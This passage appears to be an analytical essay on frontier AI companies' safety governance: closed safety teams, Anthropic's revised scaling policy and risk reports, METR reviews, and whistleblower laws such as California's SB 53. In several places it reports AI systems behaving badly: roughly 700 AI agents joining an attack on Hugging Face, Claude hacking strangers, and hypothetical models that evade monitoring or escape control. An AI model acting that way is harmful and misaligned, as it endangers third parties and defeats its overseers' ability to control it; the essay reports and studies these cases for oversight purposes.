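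Leike's criticism matches what several others told Fortune, though he joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. The team also depended heavily on requests, an arrangement Kerr would have expected to go badly. OpenAI's leaders had to divide a limited supply of chips between a product that had customers and was due in weeks, and a danger expected in years. They could have refused every request from the team even if they regretted doing so.

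The record on releases is more mixed. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date in May. An unnamed source told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut corners, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The delay to Astra two years later suggests that a bad test result can hold up a product at OpenAI. However, the Hugging Face break-in had already caused widespread alarm by then, so the delay is weaker evidence of how the company would respond to a worrying result in calmer times.

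### Closed teams, and the case for closing them

OpenAI has closed at least three teams whose names suggested a long view of AI. It dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024. That October it disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. The third was the mission alignment team, which OpenAI had created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had disbanded it in early 2026 and that its seven employees had moved to other teams. (The writer disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". A spokesperson told TechCrunch that disbanding the team was a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

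Some of the three closures are more serious than others. The Superalignment team did technical research that few others were doing. The mission alignment team was small, and its job was partly to explain the mission, so closing it may have had little effect on the safety of any model.

A company can also have good reasons to move safety staff into other teams. When Leike's team ended, OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. A safety researcher who works alongside the people building a model hears about design choices months before launch, when they are still easy to change. One in a separate department may first see the model when it is nearly finished, and must then either object to the launch date or say nothing. A separate team can also lead other employees to think safety isn't their job. By Meyer and Rowan's argument, a safety department is the kind of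 thing an organisation would set up for show, so a company that gave up the department and changed how its engineers work could be taking safety more seriously.

The case for integrating safety research into product teams is weaker when the research concerns systems that don't exist yet, such as the Superalignment team's work on AI much smarter than people. There was no product team to move that work into. Integration also changes who writes a researcher's performance review. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA's safety staff were closely integrated with the shuttle programme and depended on it for their money. They considered this part of the problem and recommended a separate technical authority with independent funding.

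The same announcement could mean integrating safety work into other teams or quietly abandoning it. The difference should show a year later in how much of their time the transferred people still spend on safety, whether they can get computing power for it, and whether any of them has delayed a launch. OpenAI could publish this information about the seven people from the mission alignment team without revealing anything useful to a rival.

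### What staff may publish

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced that he was leaving the company as the team closed. He explained that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects that mattered to him. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him. He did not accuse anyone of suppressing a particular finding. If lawyers, the press office and product managers each remove one sentence for a sensible reason, a paper can lose its substance without anyone having censored it.

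Other researchers have alleged something closer to deliberate selection. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two economists had left partly for this reason. OpenAI said that it had expanded its economic research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it builds the technology, it also had to take responsibility for outcomes. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind sometimes held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The delay seems meant to keep research from competitors more than from critics, though it affects both.

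In autumn 2026, Anthropic faced a similar conflict over an outside assessment. It let METR study how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might speed up other developers' work.

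Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss, because helping every developer move faster would be bad for safety as well as for business. But since both interests supported the same redactions, an outsider can't use them to tell which mattered more. In Anthropic's favour, METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk and listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A company mainly worried about its reputation would have been more careful about the conclusions, some of which were unflattering.

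### Anthropic's rewritten framework

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for the dangers its models posed. The third version, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors continued would not have helped anyone.

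A company can close a gap between policy and practice by changing either one, and changing the policy is usually much easier. Anthropic removed its old pledge before announcing any pause under it, so it never had to show whether it would have obeyed. A defender could say that a weak promise the company will keep is better than a strong one it would break. But the change still lost something, because the old pledge was valuable mainly for binding the company when stopping would harm its business. Competition was the most predictable reason for wanting to escape the pledge, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. It may not have known how little governments would do in the following three years, or how hard it would be to prove that a model was safe enough.

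Anthropic revised the new framework three times in ten weeks, with versions taking effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). This resembles the perpetual reform that Bromley and Powell described, but the rules also need revising because models improve every few months. Anthropic publishes each version with the changes marked, so critics can at least see what it has removed.

California's SB 53, which is meant to make AI companies keep their promises, may have encouraged Anthropic to promise less. The law can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so any company's lawyers would advise it to promise less, whatever its executives believed about AI. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. The critic Nathan Calvin describes this framework as weaker, with no binding provisions on how the company uses models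 internally. Dario Amodei has defended both the framework and the third version of the main policy as necessary for flexibility.

### The August risk report

Under the new framework, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models. The second, published in August 2026, covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter meant to catch dangerous requests.

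The gap is an example of practice departing from policy without bad faith. Anthropic had strong reasons to want the filter to work, since an attack with its models' help would be a disaster for the company as well as for the victims. People at the company that talks most about safety apparently assumed for eleven months that the filter was working, which is very close to Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence and good faith. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself, which it might not have done if it had wanted the report only for show.

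METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the previous report did not adequately support the company's conclusion that AI which automates research posed very little catastrophic risk in February 2026. The disagreement was narrower in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

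Much of the argument was about whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

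An estimate of 1.97 can't support a confident claim to be under 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2 and no bias, there would be a 44% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but not close to zero. The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered most to someone deciding whether the company should already be taking more precautions.

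This was not necessarily a cover-up. People who edit a long private document for publication tend to shorten qualifications, and Anthropic gave the full version to an evaluator that it knew might object. But an example where the editing made a risk sound greater would be reassuring.

METR's other review of the report, on misalignment, was less extensive. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

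### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the time would go towards security and alignment. He also wrote that stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

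Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he reported that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about ten hours per week of delay, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued. When the company starts the training run in January, it can use what its researchers have learned since November and make up most of the lost time.

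Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for research on improving later models during its first 14 days. Lifland's group found that this would matter more if the company kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. It used the same group's model, so the two results support each other less than they seem to.

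Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The company's 37-day wait is about a tenth of one year. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei had called it an experiment and "a first small step", and he proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, still thought the company would learn something useful by practising.

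If the six weeks were meant to fix the company's security, it is also unfair to judge them by how many days they delayed the model. Good work on preventing theft might be valuable even if it didn't delay the model at all. In its next risk report, Anthropic could show whether the work was good, for example by listing the weaknesses it found and fixed.

The announcement didn't seem to worry investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter relaying Reuters, reported that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading. That is a gain of almost $100 billion in market value, based on the number of shares implied by the offering price. Shares in a newly listed company move for many reasons, and the training delay wasn't the only news in the essay. Still, a decision that shareholders welcome is poor evidence that a company will put safety ahead of their interests.

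### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic's response to the uproar over a leaked draft AI safety bill. He listed nine things that made him wonder what sort of company it was. Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. He thought they "far outweigh" Calvin's list. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces both lists.

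A costly choice is good evidence of a company's priorities only if a company that cared solely about profit would probably have chosen differently. Cost alone doesn't show this, because companies also spend money to increase profit, as they do on advertising. The table applies this test to Amodei's list. The possible motives and the ratings are judgements, and a possible motive may not have been the real one.

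| Anthropic's choice | Cost | Possible commercial motive | As a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political hostility | Rivals must publish what Anthropic already did | Fair |
| Strict biological safeguards | Frustrated biologists; rivals use it to win sales | Avoiding blame for an attack | Good |
| Holding back its Mythos models | Part of a lead of several months | Avoiding blame for cyberattacks | Good |
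| An essay on AI policy | Very little | Influence over future laws | Weak |
| Refusing the military's terms | Government business and goodwill | Admiration from customers and recruits | Good |
| Supporting export controls | Friction with chip makers | Slower Chinese rivals | Weak |
| Refusing Chinese-controlled customers | Lost revenue | Less copying of its models | Fair |
| Long risk reports and model cards | Staff time, awkward findings | Trust; the law requires some of it | Fair |
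| Giving 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | Perhaps $55 billion | Goodwill before the flotation | Costly, but little to do with safety |

Comparing a company with its rivals helps in judging its motives. Any AI company would suffer if terrorists used its model to make a weapon, so if Anthropic's competitors still advertise looser biological safeguards, fear of blame probably isn't the whole explanation for Anthropic's strictness. Similarly, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War after Anthropic refused the department's terms, although Altman said the agreement kept similar limits.

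Delaying the release of the Mythos models was Anthropic's most expensive choice among those whose cost can be roughly measured. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had the models in February but released them generally only in June, once it had stronger protections against their use for hacking. In the meantime, it let only a few cyber-defence partners use them. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched them at exploiting security flaws. Anthropic therefore kept the models from most customers for about half of the eight months in which they were clearly ahead of that competitor. A purely commercial company might also have hesitated to sell a tool that could break into its own customers' systems, but it is hard to believe that it would have waited four months.

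Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he adds that in several cases other considerations forced the company to make them, sometimes in ways the public can't see. That is a reason to treat even the three good tests as strong hints rather than proof.

Amodei's "race to the top" strategy makes this harder to judge. The better it works, the more a responsible practice attracts talent and customers, and the less it shows about what Anthropic would give up for safety. Amodei would probably be happy with that, since he aims to make safety good for business, but it leaves open what the company would do when safety hurts the business. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the race also has a drawback, because a company that stays in front to lead by example encourages the others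 to build superintelligence faster.

An item on Calvin's list is informative only if a company that put safety first and believed in Amodei's strategy would have avoided it. His first four are a team to design chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, the use of Claude to lead 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they came before his call for the industry to slow down. The first two show very little, because a company that thinks it must be at the frontier needs chips. The other two are more awkward for Amodei, because he wants to limit AI that speeds up AI research.

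Two more items are the changes to the framework, and the last three concern what Anthropic told other people. It wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, and later retreated from this. After the White House accord on superintelligence, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It also circulated the draft bill. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled these three better and took responsibility for them, but he didn't think a company should expect to make no mistakes.

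The draft bill is the best test on either list because a federal law would bind Anthropic's rivals as well. Anthropic usually explains its compromises by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise overtake it, so if it wanted to slow down but couldn't do so alone, it should have asked for strong rules. By Calvin's account, the draft had some good provisions but would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the text translated the company's published proposals for a few congressional offices and left out things Anthropic would like to see in law. Some ideas, including Amodei's on pacing, were too new to put into legal language, according to his statement in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill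 Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

Soares says that anyone who builds superintelligence because they can't stop others from building it has an even greater duty to change those circumstances. Lobbying is the main way a company can do that. Six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei wrote in an essay that the government should be able to stop companies from training, internally using or releasing a dangerous model, and that states should be free in most areas to go further than federal law. This is a large improvement on the draft as Calvin describes it, but the next bill that Anthropic's lobbyists give Congress will be better evidence of what the company wants than an essay is.

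## Which designs protect dissent and make stated values binding?

A promise binds a company only if somebody can notice when the company breaks it and can penalize the company for doing so. Employees are usually the first to notice but have little power over their employer, while regulators, courts and directors have more power but seldom see the test results. Reporting channels, whistleblower laws and outside audits are all meant to get information about broken promises to people who can act on it.

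### What the 2024 letter asked for

The 13 current and former employees who asked for a right to warn in June 2024 wanted AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested pay. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after every other process had failed.

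OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest on the first request, since both gave up routine non-disparagement clauses. Both have also built internal channels. Neither has publicly accepted the request about confidential information, which would let employees decide when the other processes had failed.

### Reporting inside the company

An internal reporting channel is meant for problems that haven't reached the people who could fix them, perhaps because a manager kept the information back. OpenAI published its rules for raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced them with a much longer version in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff can report anonymously and may go to regulators or Congress without telling the company first. OpenAI defines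 retaliation to include isolating someone as well as firing them.

OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. For misconduct reports, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people, and the company aims to reply within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, the compliance team and subject experts check whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. They may take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the appropriate people have already dealt with it. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and it commits only to telling the employee when the review has ended.

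This process could help someone whose manager had failed to report a bad test result. It would do much less for the two OpenAI employees whose warning about poor monitoring reportedly reached executives before the Hugging Face break-in, because the executives had heard it and put speed first. A reviewer could close the case after finding that the right people had made the decision and had known the facts. OpenAI has a fair reason for this design, because researchers often disagree about risk and a company can't investigate every overruled objection. But the process can't correct leaders who know about a danger and have other priorities.

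The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on an earlier version of its Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them and was the most comprehensive policy of its kind at any frontier AI company. It also found no way to appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee and little evidence that the compliance team is independent of executives. American employers can usually dismiss people at will, so an employee may be unable to enforce a promise in a company policy in court. AIWI praised the new deadlines, but they apply to misconduct reports, not safety concerns.

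Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the company's safety framework. AIWI noted that other misconduct fell under policies Anthropic had not published. Under the framework's October 2024 version, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to the executive in charge of the framework, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about that executive to the board.

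A reporting channel that covers only breaches of one document covers less when the company removes commitments from that document. In 2025, an employee who thought Anthropic was training a model without adequate safeguards could have reported a breach of its pledge to pause. After the company dropped the pledge in February 2026, an employee with the same evidence might have had no breach to report.

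### Do staff know and trust the channels?

There is little evidence on whether employees trust these channels. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal that AIWI published in 2025, describes interviews with insiders, many of whom didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. The appeal does not give the number of interviews, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues.

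AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies. AIWI asks about reporting channels and what keeps people from speaking up, and plans to publish a report. Because the respondents will still be volunteers, a company could get a better answer by asking all its staff whether they know how to report a danger and would feel safe doing so. It could then publish the results.

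AIWI also warns insiders that people who reported internally make up more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure doesn't show which route is safer, because most people report internally first. If 95% of them do, and 90% of the retaliation falls on them, they are about half as likely to suffer it as people who go outside. If only three-quarters do, which is the share among people who won awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission, they are three times as likely.

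Anonymity also has a practical limit, because a report's contents can reveal who wrote it. If only four people have seen a test result, their manager can narrow the likely authors of a report about it to those four.

### Whom California protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some AI employees rights that don't depend on their company's goodwill. According to the definitions on the legal site FindLaw, it protects only "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries from a model that has escaped control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The definition covers a safety evaluator but probably not an engineer who works on the payment system.

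Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules, for instance by departing from its own safety framework.

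A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The rules of proof favour the employee. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, an employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

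In the earlier example of 120 rule-breakers, the company fired 10 of the 20 critics and 10 of the other 100. If it had treated critics like everyone else, it would have fired two of them. In court, it would have to explain the other eight firings, and a judge could make it produce its records. Outsiders lacked this comparison after OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026. SB 53 may not help those researchers, though, because outside safety groups are not on its list of recipients.

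A court can also stop the retaliation while the case continues, and it must consider the chilling effect on colleagues in deciding whether to do so. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who files a report monthly updates, and share reports with their directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in the report.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objected that the law does not spell out back pay or damages. It also lets companies send disputes to private arbitration, where the public would learn little. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its labour code, fills part of the gap. It covers employees in any job and makes the employer liable for damages and a $10,000 penalty, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). That penalty is small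 for a company like Anthropic, which took in that much about every nine seconds in the year to September. Section 1102.5 also protects only people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law.

### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose a product engineer in San Francisco finds that her company's chatbot sometimes talks lonely users out of taking prescribed medicine. She thinks this will seriously harm a few people every month, but she can't name a law that the company has broken. SB 53 doesn't protect her because her job has nothing to do with catastrophic incidents, the harm is spread over many conversations, and the chatbot isn't building a weapon, committing a crime or escaping control.

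A safety evaluator at the same company finds that its next model may be able to evade monitoring and attack hospital computers. The company has broken no American law in this case either, but SB 53 protects the evaluator if he has reasonable cause for his belief and reports it to one of the listed recipients.

The table compares their positions under other rules, assuming they work where each rule applies and report to their employer or a public authority. The entries are one interpretation of the rules, which courts have hardly applied to AI.

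| Rule | Engineer with the chatbot | Evaluator with the escaping model |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes |
| California, section 1102.5 | No | No |
| New York and Illinois, general whistleblower laws | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, general whistleblower law | Yes | Probably |
| European Union | Only if an EU rule is involved | Probably |
| Proposed federal AI law | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI's policy | Yes, as a company promise | Yes, as a company promise |
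| Anthropic's published policy | No | Only if the framework covers it |

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that most state laws protect only people who report legal violations, and identifies New York as the exception. New York's labour law also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The state's RAISE Act sets duties for AI developers but relies on this older law to protect employees. Illinois is a second exception, because it added similar wording to its general whistleblower law in 2025. The engineer would therefore be better protected if she moved to her company's New York office.

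Since July 1999, British law has protected workers, including Google DeepMind's staff in London, who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the danger the evaluator found might break EU law even though it broke no American law.

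The directive also requires the employer to justify any harm to someone who reported, and it sometimes protects people who go public. OpenAI explains in its policy's EU appendix that this protection may apply if the authorities failed to act in time or if the danger is imminent. An employee in San Francisco generally can't rely on the directive's protections.

None of the American rules in the table protects the engineer or the evaluator if they talk to a newspaper. Yet AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Some may not have known of a safer route, and others may have wanted to inform the public rather than an official.

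### The federal bill, and paying whistleblowers

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, and stop companies from forcing retaliation claims into arbitration. It would also cover contractors. The proposal had not become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

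Congress could also weaken the existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If such an override covered SB 53's section on employees and Congress did not replace that section, the evaluator would lose his protection.

Laws against retaliation repair harm, often years later. Some people also want governments to pay whistleblowers. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers from other industries and found that 57–67% suffered retaliation. They sampled from lists of famous cases in which the disclosure had succeeded, so an ordinary employee's risk may be very different. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and money played a part in only 27% of cases, although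 rewards were rarely available.

Beri and Baker recommend rewards of 10–30% of the penalty, similar to what the Securities and Exchange Commission pays. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the reward for each would be at most $300,000. The engineer in the earlier example had $2 million in unvested shares and put her expected loss from speaking at $400,000. Rewards on this scale wouldn't cover that loss, and she would receive nothing for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

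### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than many other employers. Publishing the details of how a biological-weapons filter failed may teach others to get around it. A researcher who reveals how a model was trained helps rivals and may speed up the race that worried the researcher. Employees can also misjudge a danger. If each of 5,000 employees had a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of wrongly deciding that they must publish a secret, the company would average about five such leaks a year.

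This is a reason to control who receives a secret, but not to keep it inside the company. A regulator with secure computers and a duty of confidentiality can read a report without helping a terrorist or a competitor. Since 2016, American law has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. Congress could extend this protection to reports of serious dangers that involve no violation, with little risk to the companies' secrets.

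Finding a recipient who understands the report is harder. An attorney general's office may have nobody who can judge whether a model's written reasoning still reveals its plans, and many of the people who can judge this work for AI companies. This is why the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted an independent expert organisation to receive reports. The law could list a few approved evaluators, require them to keep secrets, and protect employees who talk to them.

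### Evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators address a different failure, in which a company judges its own safety and decides what the public hears about it. METR and Redwood Research spent six days with OpenAI's records and found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their report clarified the scale of the attack and how the agents had behaved, according to NPR, though the two groups called their investigation brief.

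In September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House that commits them to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that a company can break it without paying a fine. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that voluntary schemes let a company share what it likes and hide the rest. The article's examples include OpenAI disclosing the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and keeping another incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. (Koch also co-leads AIWI, so much of the published criticism of the companies' reporting systems comes from one small group.)

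A company that invites outside evaluators can still limit what they learn. It can give them too little time, choose which records they see, redact their report or not ask them back. Evaluators are harder to control if they choose their own questions and are allowed to say publicly when the company refuses a request.

Evaluators could protect dissenters by routinely interviewing many employees. If an evaluator meets only employees who ask for a meeting, a manager who sees the list of meetings can tell who complained. Interviewing 50 employees chosen at random along with two who asked would prevent the manager from identifying those two from the list.

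Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them. In an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and that the factories cut their pollution.

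Illinois could copy the random assignment and the common fund. But the Gujarat auditors had instruments to measure smoke and a state limit to compare it with. An AI company's auditors may have to check the company against a safety framework it wrote itself, which is easy to comply with if it is vague.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to prevent shareholders from forcing the company to put profit ahead of its purpose. The trust elects most of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive, so an investor who wanted Anthropic to skip its safeguards could not gain control by buying shares.

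The trust offers much less protection against the founders, who have a majority of the vote on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Fortune reported that the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though the company's rules allow it to be amended.

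If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is strongest when employees agree with it, and after several years of rapid hiring they might not. They also own shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so they would lose a lot of money if the trustees gave up revenue for safety. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it could not make the dismissal last once nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

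The trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's leaders on an important decision, so nobody can say how it would fare if it did. The trustees don't work at the company, and they can only act on what they know. Anthropic could let any employee write to them in confidence, and publish that rule, with little effort or expense.

### How aviation collects mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

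The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA's staff remove identifying details, look for hazards and send out alerts. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

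NASA has received more than two million reports and states that it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It can't use the reports to calculate how often something goes wrong, because a rise may only mean that more people are reporting. Reports also don't guarantee action. In November 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash and four months before the second, an American captain used the system to complain that the aircraft's flight manual was almost criminally insufficient.

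AI companies could use a similar system for near misses, such as Anthropic's eleven-month gap in a filter. Two features of aviation would be hard to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed report might point to a single team. The waiver also protects pilots from a regulator, whereas AI researchers mostly fear their employer. Companies would have to promise not to search for the people who report, and somebody would need the power to punish companies that broke that promise.

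### How the nuclear regulator protects workers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids nuclear plants from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns, and it can fine a plant's owner or suspend its licence. Workers can also file a complaint against their employer with the Department of Labor. In 1996 the commission issued a policy statement, rather than a rule, telling plant owners that it expected a "safety-conscious work environment", in which people feel free to raise concerns with managers or the government. The commission has inspectors at every plant, so workers can talk to one on site.

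The commission's toughest use of these powers came at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where an engineer, George Galatis, had complained about how the company handled spent fuel. In October 1996, while all three reactors were shut down, the commission ordered the owner to improve its treatment of employees' concerns and pay for an independent group to oversee the work. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did. The owner had a strong reason to convince its workers that they could speak up, because it earned nothing from a reactor while it was closed.

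The system has also failed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Managers had put production ahead of finding the cause for years. In 2016, twenty years after the commission announced what it expected, it warned the owner of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee that reactor operators there did not feel free to raise concerns.

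A nuclear plant must follow thousands of detailed requirements, so a worker with a safety concern can usually point to one the plant may have broken. AI companies have few such requirements and wrote many of them themselves. If the law allowed it, a regulator could still order an AI company to stop training until an independent group had interviewed its staff. The delay would cost the company more than any fine in SB 53.
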